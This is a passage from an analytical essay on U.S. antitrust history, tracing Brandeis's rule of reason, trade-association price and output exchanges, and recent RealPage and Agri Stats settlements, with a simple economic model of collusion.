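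The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918) was an exchange with 1,600 members, including brokers, millers and owners of grain elevators. Members sold grain already in Chicago and made contracts to deliver grain in a later month. They also bought grain "to arrive", meaning grain that was already on its way to Chicago or that the seller promised to ship within a certain time. Most sellers of this grain were country dealers and farmers in eleven states, from Ohio to the Dakotas. A Chicago buyer would mail offers to hundreds of country dealers in the afternoon, naming a price for any number of carloads, and the dealers had until 9:30 the next business morning to accept.

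The Board's regular session ended at 1:15. A special session for grain to arrive, known as the Call, followed and was usually over by two o'clock. Until 1906 each member could offer country dealers whatever price he liked at any time of day. That year the Board adopted the Call rule. From the end of the Call until 9:30 the next business morning, the only price members could pay or offer for wheat, corn, oats or rye to arrive was the closing bid at the Call.

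Suppose the closing bid for corn was 50 cents a bushel. Every member who wrote to a dealer in Iowa that afternoon had to offer 50 cents. If news at three o'clock made corn worth 51 cents, nobody on the Board could offer more than 50 cents until the morning. If the news made it worth 49, members could stop sending offers. The rule could therefore hold the price down for a few hours but not hold it up. A dealer who wanted more could wait for the next session or try another market, such as St. Louis or Omaha.

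The government sued in 1913, arguing that powerful traders had agreed not to bid against one another, like the meat packers whose cattle agreement the Court had condemned in 1905. It asked why sellers of wheat stored in Chicago should have a competitive market in the afternoon when sellers of wheat in the country did not. The Board replied that it wanted to shorten its members' hours and to break a monopoly that four or five Chicago warehousemen had gained in grain to arrive. The government said the purpose was irrelevant. The trial judge agreed, struck the Board's explanation from the record, and banned the rule.

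### Brandeis's test

The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Brandeis reasoned that every agreement about trade restrains somebody, so a judge can't condemn an agreement just for restraining competition. The true test was whether the restraint "merely regulates and perhaps thereby promotes competition" or may suppress or even destroy it. To apply this test, a judge should normally consider what is special about the trade, how it worked before and after the restraint, what kind of restraint it is, and what it has done or is likely to do. The restraint's history was also relevant, as were the evil the parties believed they faced, why they chose this remedy and what they wanted to achieve. Good intentions would not make a harmful rule lawful, but knowing the parties' intentions could help a judge interpret the facts and predict the rule's effects.

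Brandeis then applied the test himself. The rule covered a small part of the grain shipped to Chicago, for a small part of the business day, and left members free to pay any price in other markets. The government had not tried to show that the rule changed prices or hurt anyone. Before 1906, buyers had bid privately, and country dealers had sold without knowing the state of the market. The rule gave members who wanted grain a reason to attend the Call and bid in public, because the closing bid would bind them for the rest of the day. Brandeis found that the rule had spread the trade among many more Chicago merchants and reduced country dealers' risks, so the dealers could work on smaller margins and pay farmers more.

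The government had already answered most of this by arguing that nearly all the benefits came from other parts of the rule and that only the restriction on prices was illegal. The Board could have held a public Call every day and let members bid as they liked afterwards. Brandeis's point about attendance is a partial reply, but he cited no evidence that the Call would have failed without the restriction. He also decided the case on the existing record, even though he held that the trial judge was wrong to exclude evidence about the rule's purpose.

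### A list without weights

Critics usually complain that the test tells judges what to consider but not how much each factor counts. If a rule costs farmers a little money each afternoon but brings fifty more merchants into the trade, Brandeis's opinion gives a judge no way to decide which effect matters more. In the 1930s Weston wrote that the rule of reason supplied no "reliable index" to what the Sherman Act meant. Ned Cavanagh, a law professor whose abstract Sokol posted, finds that Brandeis's version has proven "unwieldy in the hands of trial judges", who have struggled to develop consistent standards. *Sailing A Sea Of Doubt*, another critique, quotes the Harvard law professor Phillip Areeda, who called reasonableness "a vagrant standard" unless the purposes of antitrust law constrain it.

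Peter Carstensen, another law professor, thinks these critics are criticizing the Court for something it did not do. He studied the trial record and the lawyers' arguments, and Ernst (2023) reproduces his summary in *Carstensen on the Chicago Board of Trade Case*. Carstensen concludes that the Board's members were jointly creating a more efficient market for certain grains, and that the rule most likely protected this work from people who would exploit it. For example, a member could stay away from the Call, wait for others to produce a reliable price by bidding openly there, and then mail country dealers an offer a quarter of a cent higher. If enough members did this, nobody would have much reason to bid seriously at the Call.

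Carstensen reads the Call rule as a limited restraint that served a larger lawful project, like the promise of Taft's baker not to compete with the buyer of his bakehouse. On this reading, the Court had only to ask what the restraint did for the project, which is much easier than deciding whether all its good effects outweigh all its bad ones. This account explains why Brandeis paid so much attention to attendance at the Call. But Brandeis did not limit his test in this way, and later judges have worked from his broad wording.

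Areeda's guide for federal judges, *The "Rule of Reason" in Antitrust Analysis* (1981), turned Brandeis's list into three questions. A judge should ask what harm the agreement may do to competition, whether it serves a legitimate and important purpose, and whether the parties could achieve that purpose with less harm. Areeda thought that one answer would settle many cases, and that the hardest part was weighing serious harm against serious benefits. He gave the example of twenty firms that want to do research together. Four groups of five might do it as well and leave some rivalry, but a court can't be sure, and someone will always suggest ten groups of two. He therefore preferred to ask whether a restraint was "reasonably necessary" rather than whether it was the mildest one imaginable. Brandeis did not ask the third question, about less harmful means, and the government's main objection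 to the Call rule falls under it.

### The Board's size

The Board was powerful, and Brandeis called Chicago the leading grain market in the world. If he had excused cooperation only because the firms were small, he would have had serious difficulty justifying the Board's rule. He relied instead on the rule's narrow scope and the number of other markets open to sellers. The case is therefore good evidence for the conduct reading of Brandeis, under which an agreement must be open and voluntary and do little harm, whoever makes it.

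The size reading still has some support. The members were separate businesses, and Brandeis praised the rule partly for letting more of them share a trade that, according to the Board, a few warehousemen had controlled. He might have been much less tolerant if those warehousemen had written the rule. He also approved the rule without any public supervisor in place. Congress added supervision later through the Grain Futures Act of 1922, which let a federal commission exclude people who tried to manipulate grain prices. The Board sued to stop the Act, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1923.

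### Coal producers in the Depression

In *Appalachian Coals* (1933) the Supreme Court took a similar approach to a struggling industry. To stop undercutting one another, 137 producers had set up a single agency to sell their coal. They mined about 12 percent of the soft coal produced east of the Mississippi, but more than half of the coal in their own region. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for a majority that included Brandeis, said that the Sherman Act had a "generality and adaptability" like that of a constitutional provision. He looked at the state of the coal trade and the competition the producers faced, and found no evidence that the plan would injure competition in the markets where they sold. Because the agency had not yet started work, this finding was a prediction, and the Court allowed the government to come back to court if it proved wrong.

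Weston noticed that the case brought the law on agreements closer to the law on merged companies. Hughes saw no reason to drive producers to merge if they could correct the same abuses by milder means. Brandeis had made nearly the same argument about small manufacturers in 1913.

The coal producers' victory did not last. In *Socony* (1940), Justice Douglas distinguished their agency from the oil companies' buying programme. He said the agency had not been designed to fix prices in the general market, and that its effect on prices had been only a guess because it had not begun operating. After that, firms could not defend a price agreement by pointing to the condition of their industry. Carrier and Lemley's *Rule or Reason?* (2025) cites *Appalachian Coals* only for the principle that a plaintiff who can't show harm to competition loses. The coal producers were fortunate that the Court judged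 their plan before the agency began selling. It would have had to set a price for the coal of 137 competitors, and a year of sales would have shown whether customers were paying more.

### The engineers' safety defence

The defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) said they were protecting the public, whereas the coal producers had wanted to rescue their own industry. The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics barred members from giving a client any figure that would let the client compare engineers on price before choosing one. The client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation and then negotiate a fee, turning to another engineer only if the negotiations failed. An engineer whose client insisted on competitive bids had to withdraw.

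The Society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering. Engineers' fees were about 5 percent of construction costs, but their work determined 50 to 80 percent of those costs. An economical building takes time to design, and an engineer who has bid low can save time by specifying a wasteful one. On a $10 million building, the fee would be about $500,000. Bidding that cut the fee by a fifth would save the client $100,000, but a hurried design that added 1 percent to the cost of the building would cancel that saving. The Society also said that choosing the lowest bidder regardless of ability would endanger public health and safety.

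The trial judge made no finding on whether competition had actually produced dangerous work, and the Supreme Court held that none was necessary. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices on this point, explained that under the rule of reason courts consider only arguments about a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it. The Society was arguing that competition itself was harmful, which Stevens called a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In a passage quoted in IR Global's *Classic Antitrust Cases*, he treated safety as one element of a bargain, like quality and service, that would be taken into account under free competition. The ban was also very broad, covering simple and complicated jobs, and experienced and novice clients alike.

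This is a good answer to the argument about wasteful buildings. A client who fears a hurried design can ignore the low bids and hire the engineer with the best reputation, and the ban only restricted clients who wanted to compare prices. It is a weaker answer on safety, because most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer. They are like the neighbours of the houses with unguarded stoves. A better reason to reject the defence is that, as Carrier and Lemley put it, governments may decide that other values override competition, while private parties may not. A state can license engineers and enforce a building code. The Society's members stood to earn higher fees from their own rule, so they were poor judges of how much competition the public could safely have.

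Stevens quoted Brandeis's remark that every agreement restrains, and their tests are similar. Brandeis had also made the effect on competition decisive and used purpose mainly to predict it. But he ended the grain opinion by noting the special appeal of rules that shorten the working day, a benefit to traders that is unrelated to competition and that a court could not count in an agreement's favor after 1978.

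### What safety rules can still do

The Court accepted that professional ethical norms may regulate and promote competition, and that a court may then consider them under the rule of reason. It also said the Society could ask the trial judge to allow a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. Such a guideline could help competition, because clients can compare bids only if the bids are honest. Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision in the Case of the National Society of Professional Engineers*, reassured fellow engineers that the decision only stopped the Society from preventing members from bidding and did not require anyone to bid.

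Some lawyers thought the Court had still gone too far. Blackmun, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, agreed that the engineers should lose, but did not want to suggest that every ethical rule with an overall anticompetitive effect was illegal. Areeda thought the majority's language suited serious restraints but was perhaps too strict for slight ones. He imagined the three television networks agreeing to set aside two prime-time hours a week for cultural programmes. The public might benefit and competition would hardly suffer, but that benefit would not obviously be an increase in competition. Areeda expected lawyers to get around this problem by saying that such agreements corrected a market failure, such as every network's tendency to pursue the same large audience.

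If the foundries in the earlier example agreed on a common fire test and published the results, they could argue that buyers could now compare stoves on safety as well as price. Courts generally judge standard-setting bodies under the rule of reason, so a court would consider the argument. An agreement that every foundry must fit the $5 guard is harder to defend, because a court that followed Stevens strictly would not count the benefit to the neighbours. Rival AI developers that propose to slow down together face the same difficulty. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert says that the engineers' case arguably rules out weighing safety against lost competition.

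### *Alston* and the missing step

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged limits that the National Collegiate Athletic Association and its member colleges had placed on what athletes could receive. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order against the limits on education-related benefits. The association had argued that its rules deserved special treatment because they served social purposes beyond business. The Court rejected that argument, confirming that the principle of the engineers' case also applies to this kind of non-commercial aim.

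The Court also described the rule of reason as three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must offer a procompetitive reason for the agreement, and the plaintiff can then try to show that a less restrictive arrangement would work about as well. Carrier and Lemley object that these steps leave out the weighing of harms and benefits that was supposed to make the rule reasonable. Suppose an agreement costs buyers $10 million a year, saves them $1 million, and has no less restrictive substitute. A judge who weighs the two amounts would strike it down, but a judge who stops after the third step might uphold it. Lower courts disagree about which steps to apply. The Ninth Circuit kept a fourth step for weighing harms and benefits in a 2023 dispute between Epic Games and Apple, while other courts have adopted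 the Supreme Court's three steps. Several more weigh harms and benefits but don't ask whether a less restrictive arrangement was available.

*Alston* may also make it easier to approve some agreements. Courts have long used a "quick look" to condemn restraints whose harm was obvious. Leslie (2022), in *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval*, argues that the Court turned this into a way of quickly clearing restraints, without acknowledging the change. One of the Court's examples was a joint venture with about 5 or 6 percent of its market, which Bork had approved as a judge in 1986. If lower courts follow that example, size will matter more than it did in Brandeis's grain opinion, and small groups will benefit, though they still could not fix prices.

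### Whether the results are predictable

*Tracing the Evolving Scope* (Rooney, 2021) describes how courts have relied more on the rule of reason since 1977. Carrier counted 897 rule-of-reason decisions between June 1977 and February 2021. In 809 of them, or 90 percent, the plaintiff lost for failing to show a substantial harm to competition. (Carrier and Lemley's main text gives this figure as 97 percent, which seems to be the share of cases that ended without the judge weighing harms against benefits.) Judges did that weighing in only 26 cases, and less often over time: in 20 of 495 decisions up to early 1999, 5 of the next 222, and 1 of the last 180.

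*Moving Beyond Caricature and Characterization* defends the modern rule as structured and guided by economic principles, and acknowledges that defendants win the overwhelming proportion of cases. Outcomes are therefore predictable, but mostly because of the burden on plaintiffs. That doesn't show that judges can reliably assess an agreement's purpose and setting, as Brandeis asked them to do. Firms considering an unusual agreement need to know what will happen if a plaintiff does prove harm, and 26 decisions in 44 years are too few to predict that.

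Researchers could learn more by giving a dozen experienced judges the records of forty past agreements, with the names and outcomes removed, and asking each judge to decide them alone. Half the judges could use Brandeis's list and half could use Areeda's questions. If judges using the same method mostly agreed, that method would be predictable. If only the judges using Areeda's questions agreed, the problem would be Brandeis's list and not looking at purpose and setting in general.

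Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, so the researchers would also need cases where later prices and output show what the agreement did. The Call rule might be one. The Board adopted it in 1906 and dropped it after the government sued, so the prices country dealers received before, during and after the rule could show whether Brandeis was right that it helped farmers.

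## Whether sharing prices and output among rivals helps small firms compete

Small firms that are barred from agreeing on prices can still tell one another what they charge and how much they produce. Brandeis thought the law should let them, because a company with many plants already has the figures that the owner of a single plant lacks. The danger is that firms will stop cutting prices once their rivals can see every cut. The Supreme Court decided four cases on this question between 1921 and 1925, and Brandeis took part in all of them.

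### Eddy's open-price plan

The practice grew out of a plan by Arthur Jerome Eddy, a Chicago lawyer. According to *Price Reporting by Trade Associations* (Kern, 1955), manufacturers who had directly suppressed competition turned to Eddy's plan after the government sued U.S. Steel in 1911. In *The New Competition* (1912), Eddy described business as moving from competition to cooperation. His chapter *The Open-Price Policy* blames the old kind of competition on secret prices, which a seller quotes privately to each buyer. Fixed prices, which sellers set together, were the mark of an illegal combination. Under an open-price plan, each firm would set its own price and tell its rivals what it was.

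Members of an open-price association reported their bids and contracts to a secretary. They could cut prices as often as they liked, provided they reported the cuts. At meetings, members went through one another's bids and contracts using the secretary's records. Eddy predicted in *Open-Price Association* that nine-tenths of the complaints would be about failures to report, and that for many months no member would escape criticism. Builders needed a different arrangement because each job has its own specifications, so the prices of finished jobs are of little use. Kern describes a lawful version in which each firm sent its bid to a central office only after giving it to the customer.

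Eddy knew that many recruits would come from failed price-fixing schemes and would distrust one another, so he advised organizers to go no further than the most sceptical member would accept. He also saw a legal risk in casual talk about prices, because if everyone at a meeting announced his price, a court might infer a moral promise to keep it there. His own plan carried a similar risk. A meeting that exposes members who hide their price cuts also tells everyone who is cutting prices, and cartels usually break down because members can't find that out in time.

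### The hardwood lumber case

The first of the four cases was the Supreme Court's *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921). An association of hardwood producers ran an "Open Competition Plan" in which 365 of its 400 members took part. They operated 465 mills, about 5 percent of the country's hardwood mills, and produced a third of its hardwood. Brandeis called them "small rivals", and most probably were small compared with U.S. Steel. But on these figures, the average mill in the plan produced more than nine times as much as the average mill outside it.

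Members told the association almost everything about their business:

| What each member sent in | What came back to every member |
|---|---|
| Every day: exact copies of orders and invoices, with the buyer's name | Every week: each sale with its price and buyer, and each member's shipments |
| Every month: production and stock on hand, by grade | Every month: each member's production and stock |
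| Every month: a price list, with changes reported at once | Every month: a summary of all the lists, with changes sent on immediately |

The association could audit the reports and send inspectors to check how members graded their lumber. A member who stopped reporting no longer received the reports. The weekly sales report went out by Saturday and covered sales up to the previous Tuesday, so members learned of each other's sales within about four to ten days.

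The plan also had features missing from its original written rules. Members met 49 times between January 1919 and February 1920, about once a week somewhere in the region. Before each meeting, they answered questions about their expected production over the next two months, whether they planned to shut down, and where they thought the market was going. F. R. Gadd, the "Manager of Statistics", turned the answers and reports into market letters full of advice. In May 1919, under the heading "Stop, Look and Listen", he warned that overproduction would "spell disaster". Other letters said there was no good reason to cut prices.

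Justice John Clarke, writing for six justices, held that the plan was a disguised agreement to limit output and raise prices. He quoted members who spoke against running mills at night, and letters from members thanking Gadd for higher prices. One member wrote that he had raised his price for an oak product by $6 per thousand feet because the first report showed him that others were getting more. During 1919 the prices of the most widely used grades rose by 33 to 296 percent for oak, 60 to 343 percent for gum and 55 to 181 percent for ash. Clarke admitted that prices were rising generally that year and that wet weather may have limited production, but he concluded that the plan had contributed greatly to the increase.

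In his dissent, which Justice Joseph McKenna joined, Brandeis replied that nobody had been forced to do anything. Mills charged different prices and ran at different shares of their capacity. Members ignored the warnings about overproduction. They ran mills at night where they could, bought new machinery on an unprecedented scale, and paid heavily for tractors to haul logs out of flooded forests. The association sent every report to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and opened its district meetings to the public. The government already published figures for grain, cotton, coal and oil, but nobody published them for hardwood. Isolated mills were therefore at a disadvantage against city dealers, and against large lumber companies that could afford their own statisticians.

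Brandeis had the better evidence on output. Clarke showed that some members wanted to limit production, but Brandeis had evidence that many were trying hard to increase it. Clarke had the better evidence on price. Brandeis accepted that the plan might have raised average prices for a time, but he thought a combination was illegal only if it coerced someone. The two opinions describe the same plan so differently because Clarke was worried about buyers paying more as a result of Gadd's letters, and Brandeis didn't think the law covered that harm.

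But higher prices alone don't prove collusion. Suppose one mill sells oak for $50 because its owner hasn't heard that others get $60. If only sellers see the weekly report, he will raise his price to $60 and the average will go up, even if nobody has agreed to anything. If buyers see it too, those who have been paying $60 can point to the $50 sale, and prices may settle somewhere in between. So it matters who received the reports, and the justices disagreed about that. Clarke said that they went only to sellers. Brandeis said that nothing had been kept from buyers, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who dissented separately, also called the information public. But Brandeis's examples were copies filed with two government agencies and meetings that buyers could attend, and neither would have helped a furniture maker much in negotiating over a carload of oak.

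Brandeis ended with his old argument that restricting cooperation could push firms to merge. The Court had allowed U.S. Steel to control half of its industry and United Shoe Machinery to control practically all of its own. He asked whether stopping several hundred lumber firms from sharing information might lead them to combine into another trust. Weston gave this argument some indirect support in the 1930s, noting that firms in 1890 had a stronger desire for outright monopoly because they had not yet fully developed milder ways of softening competition, such as exchanging statistics and announcing prices openly. But sharing information can only replace a merger in this way if it reduces competition, and Brandeis denied that it had done so in the hardwood trade.

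### What Brandeis's votes show

The three later cases concerned much smaller groups of firms.

| Case | Firms | Share of output | Terms | Result | Brandeis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *American Column and Lumber* (1921) | 365 | About one-third | Members' individual sales, prices and stocks; forecasts and advice; frequent meetings | Illegal, 6–3 | Dissented |
| *American Linseed Oil* (1923) | 12 | "A very large part" | Individual prices and buyers; compulsory meetings; deposits to guarantee obedience; reports hidden from buyers | Illegal, unanimous | Joined |
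| *Maple Flooring* (1925) | 22 | 70 percent in 1922 | Average costs; freight rates; past sales and stocks without members' names; figures published | Legal, 6–3 | Joined |
| *Cement Manufacturers* (1925) | 19 | No national figure; mills in five eastern states | Production and stocks; freight rates; credit information; checks on builders who ordered more than a job needed | Legal, 6–3 | Joined |

The flooring case was harder than the table suggests. The United States (1924) argued in its reply brief that the association's "average costs" were really agreed minimum prices. If every firm has the same cost figure and the same book of freight rates, each can work out the same delivered price for any town without discussing it. Justice Stone, writing for the majority, held that the government had not proved such an agreement, and that firms could lawfully share past information and then make their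 own decisions.

Brandeis's votes fit the view that he cared mainly about conduct better than the view that he cared mainly about size. He voted for the flooring makers, although there were only 22 of them and their 70 percent share was more than twice the 30 percent in the antitrust bill he had helped draft. On size alone, they should have worried him more than the lumbermen did. He voted against the twelve linseed crushers, another small group with a large share. The crushers had put up money that they would lose if they disobeyed, and they kept their reports from buyers, while the flooring makers published their figures and could charge what they liked.

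This evidence has limits, because Brandeis wrote an opinion only in the hardwood case, and a justice may join an opinion without agreeing with every line. His dissent also gives size some importance. He wrote that the essence of restraint is power, and that power "may arise merely out of position", so a dominant firm's advice can amount to a command even without a threat. Brandeis seems to have thought that large firms were more likely to be coercive, but he still wanted some evidence of coercion.

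Carrott's *The Supreme Court and American Trade Associations, 1921–1925* (1970) attributes the Court's new attitude mainly to a society that had come to value cooperation in business. But the Court's membership had also changed. Only three members of the hardwood majority were still there in 1925, and two of them, Taft and James McReynolds, dissented in the flooring case. Only the third, Willis Van Devanter, voted against the lumbermen and for the flooring makers, perhaps only because he thought the flooring plan was milder.

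### How fast detection supports collusion

Economists have a simple model of when information about rivals is enough to keep prices up. Suppose *n* equal firms sell the same product and together earn a profit of *P* a week at the cartel price. Each firm's share is *P/n*. A dollar received next week is worth *d* dollars today, where *d* is a little less than 1. A firm that keeps to the cartel price forever therefore has profits worth

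(*P/n*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = *P* / [*n*(1 − *d*)].

A firm that cheats charges slightly less than the others and takes the whole market. It earns about *P* a week until its rivals find out, which takes *T* weeks. After that there is a permanent price war and nobody makes any profit. Cheating is therefore worth

*P*(1 + *d* + … + *d*^(*T*−1)) = *P*(1 − *d*^*T*) / (1 − *d*).

Each firm will keep to the cartel price if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means that 1/*n* must be at least 1 − *d*^*T*. Rearranged, collusion holds if

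*d*^*T* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

If twelve firms split $1,200 a week equally and *d* = 0.99, each firm's $100 a week has a present value of $10,000. If rivals take eight weeks to notice a price cut, cheating is worth about $9,270, so nobody cheats. If they take nine weeks, it is worth about $10,380 and the cartel fails. With 365 firms that also earn $100 a week each, a cheat who captured the whole market would make $36,500 in the first week, far more than the $10,000 from cooperating, so the firms can't collude even if rivals notice a price cut after only one week.

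This seems to support Brandeis's dissent, since the lumbermen learned of one another's sales after about a week, and there were far too many of them to collude with that delay. It also supports his vote in the linseed case. But in the model, the 22 flooring makers could collude with a delay of up to four weeks, so their sharing was safe only if the published totals hid which firm had cut its price.

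The result for 365 firms depends heavily on the assumptions. A weekly discount factor of 0.99 makes a dollar a year from now worth 59 cents today, which is reasonable if firms think the arrangement may soon collapse. At an ordinary interest rate of about 5 percent a year, however, *d* is about 0.999, and 365 firms could collude with a two-week delay. The model also assumes equal firms, identical products, no outside competitors, and a price war that never ends.

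The most important assumption is that any one firm could serve the whole market, but no hardwood mill could have supplied the entire country. If a mill could at most double its sales by running at night, cheating would bring in $200 a week instead of $100, however many other mills there were. The condition becomes *d*^*T* ≥ 1/2, and with *d* = 0.99 collusion holds with a delay of up to 68 weeks. So having many firms doesn't make an exchange safe if none of them can grow quickly. The lumbermen's best defence was that two-thirds of the hardwood came from mills outside the plan. If members had cut output to raise prices, the outsiders could have sold more, unless wet forests limited their output too.

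### What happened to prices

The best historical evidence comes from the Sugar Institute, a trade association formed in December 1927 by fourteen firms with nearly all of the country's cane-refining capacity. In a 2001 article, the economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied detailed notes of its weekly meetings. The Institute got the refiners to use the same terms of sale and stick to the prices they announced, but it did not fix prices or output. These rules made secret discounts much easier to spot, and Genesove and Mullin found that they raised prices. Members used the meetings to work out what the rules meant, to explain moves that others might mistake for cheating, and to decide whether anyone had cheated. In 1936 the Supreme Court let the refiners keep announcing prices but barred them from agreeing to stick to those prices, and Brandeis did not dissent.

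The refiners did not behave quite as the model predicts. Some cheated, but the others retaliated only mildly and the arrangement survived. Firms that meet every week may be able to hold a price without threatening a permanent price war, so discussion can help them in a way that a table of figures does not. Both the lumbermen and the linseed crushers met regularly. If the refiners' experience is a good guide, Gadd's letters and the 49 meetings were more dangerous than the reports of past sales.

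Evidence from Denmark is worse for Brandeis, because the information was public. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began collecting and publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped to increase competition by helping buyers. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard reported in 1997 that average prices of these grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. They found that other possible causes, such as a building boom or plants running at full capacity, explained little of the increase. Concrete sets too quickly to travel far, so each region had few sellers. Secret discounts had probably been the main form of competition, and publication removed the reason to offer them, since every other customer could ask for the same price.

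A study of Chilean petrol stations has a stronger design because the government introduced its price-disclosure website in stages. This let the economist Fernando Luco compare stations already covered by the policy with those that were not. In a 2019 article, he found that stations' margins, the difference between selling price and cost, rose by 9 percent on average. They rose most in low-income areas and least in high-income areas, and the effect depended on how much local drivers searched for cheap petrol. The website gave stations a reason to compete where drivers used it, but elsewhere it mainly helped stations watch one another.

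Brandeis thought that making information public did all that could be done to protect buyers from extortion. The Danish and Chilean results show that this protection can fail when there are few sellers nearby or when buyers don't use the information. But both studies concern prices identified by seller, not totals without sellers' names like those in the flooring case. They also don't show whether the information helped small sellers survive, which was Brandeis's main reason for wanting it.

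### RealPage and Agri Stats

The same dispute has returned with much faster reporting. RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The department also alleged that rules built into the software tended to push rents above the competitive level, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage meetings. According to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. That is close to the lumbermen's share, but a tenant in Charlotte can't rent from landlords across the country.

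The RealPage settlement bars the company from using competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least twelve months old and do not come from active leases. One exception should particularly help small landlords. An owner without two years of figures for a property, or for a comparable one, may draw on data from another owner's property in a different metropolitan area. This gives a new landlord some of the information a large one already has, without sharing data among local rivals.

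A federal court in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, while the state's own case continued. In July, the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) set out a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords the department had sued. In a separate class action, renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that case, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026), which cites a filing of October 15. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. These settlements did not require a court to decide whether the exchange was illegal.

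Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, ran an exchange for meat processors that closely resembled the hardwood plan. According to the government's complaint, printed in the Federal Register notice *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), processors sent data directly from their accounting systems. Agri Stats audited the figures, converted them to common measures and returned them in books at least an inch and a half thick. Its weekly chicken reports came out on Thursdays and covered the previous week's prices. To get the reports, a processor had to supply complete data for each of its plants. Agri Stats refused to sell them to grocery stores, restaurants or farmers, whereas the lumbermen's association had invited buyers to its meetings.

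The complaint also says that executives at some of the largest processors could not recall ever using the reports to cut a price and gain market share. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors there was no point in raising production, because Agri Stats data showed nobody else was going to. These are allegations and selected quotations, so they don't show how much prices rose, but they are hard to reconcile with Brandeis's hope that information would help firms compete.

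Under a settlement filed in May 2026, Agri Stats would have to stop sharing sales reports and other nonpublic prices among competing processors. Its other data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, and it would have to offer most of its reports for sale to anyone. Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026) reports that the company could also no longer reveal who contributed data or rank companies against each other. The American Economic Liberties Project, which opposes monopolies, criticizes the settlement as too weak in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*. It says Agri Stats could still issue some sales reports, tell processors how they compare with competitors, and send consultants to competing firms. The public comment period has ended, but as of early December 2026 there was no report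 that the federal court in Minnesota had approved the settlement.

The model suggests that the 45-day delay would do little on its own. With *d* = 0.99, up to fifteen equal firms could still collude if they learned of price cuts 45 days late, and the complaint names only eight pork processors. RealPage's twelve-month rule is much stricter, since no more than two equal firms could collude with a year's delay. The Agri Stats settlement therefore depends mainly on keeping prices and company names out of the reports. Selling the reports to grocery stores and restaurants should also help, because large professional buyers are more likely to use them than Chilean drivers were to check a website.

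Private suits over meat prices continue. PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois approved about $90 million in settlements involving six turkey producers. Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit* describes an order sending some claims against Tyson and another company to trial and dismissing claims against other defendants. Martin's *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (2026) reports that consumers in the chicken litigation asked in August for final approval of a settlement that would make Agri Stats change its reports.

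### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If the hardwood association's sales reports survive, researchers could start by comparing its members with similar mills outside the plan, before and after a court restricted the exchange. If Brandeis was right, remote mills should have gained most from the plan, because they had known least about the market, and members should have expanded output about as fast as outsiders. If Clarke was right, members should have produced less than similar outsiders while the plan was running, especially after Gadd's warnings. Prices alone would not distinguish between the two views, because outsiders could also charge more when members held back production.

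Agri Stats paused its turkey and pork reports in late 2019 because of the private lawsuits but continued to report on chicken, which allows a modern comparison. If the reports had been keeping prices high, processors' margins on turkey and pork should have fallen relative to those on chicken. The pandemic disrupted meat plants a few months later, so researchers would have to look at several years and allow for feed costs and plant closures.

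An experiment would give a clearer answer. A competition authority could choose forty separate local markets for a product such as gravel, collect prices, output and costs from every seller, and divide the markets into four groups of ten. It could publish nothing in the first group, send firm-by-firm prices only to sellers in the second, publish those prices to everyone in the third, and publish only totals several months old in the fourth. After five years it could compare margins, total output and the number of surviving small firms. If small firms survived more often with the old totals and buyers paid no more, Brandeis would have been right about the kind of exchange he approved in the flooring case. If small firms survived only where margins also rose, the exchange would have helped them by making buyers pay more.

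## Whether fixed retail prices protect small shops, and who pays

Under resale price maintenance, a manufacturer sets the price shops charge for its product, whereas firms that only share figures can still choose their own prices. Brandeis thought the practice would help both small manufacturers and small shops. American law first forbade it, then enforced it in most states for about forty years, and then forbade it again. Since 2007 federal courts have judged it case by case.

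### The medicine maker's contracts

The Dr. Miles Medical Company made remedies from secret formulas. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dr. Miles Medical Co. v. Park & Sons Co* (1911) describes the company's contracts with more than 400 wholesalers and 25,000 retail druggists. Wholesalers could sell only to dealers the company approved, and druggists promised never to charge less than the price printed on the package. Each package contained a card with a serial number. John D. Park & Sons, a wholesaler, refused to sign. It bought medicine from dealers who had signed, defaced the numbers and sold at cut prices, so Dr. Miles sued.

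Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority, reasoned that the extra profit from a fixed retail price would go to the druggists, since the company had already been paid the price it asked. An agreement among the druggists to fix that price would have been void, and Hughes saw no reason to treat the company better for getting the same result through thousands of identical contracts. He held that once the company had sold the medicine, the public was entitled to any competition among the dealers.

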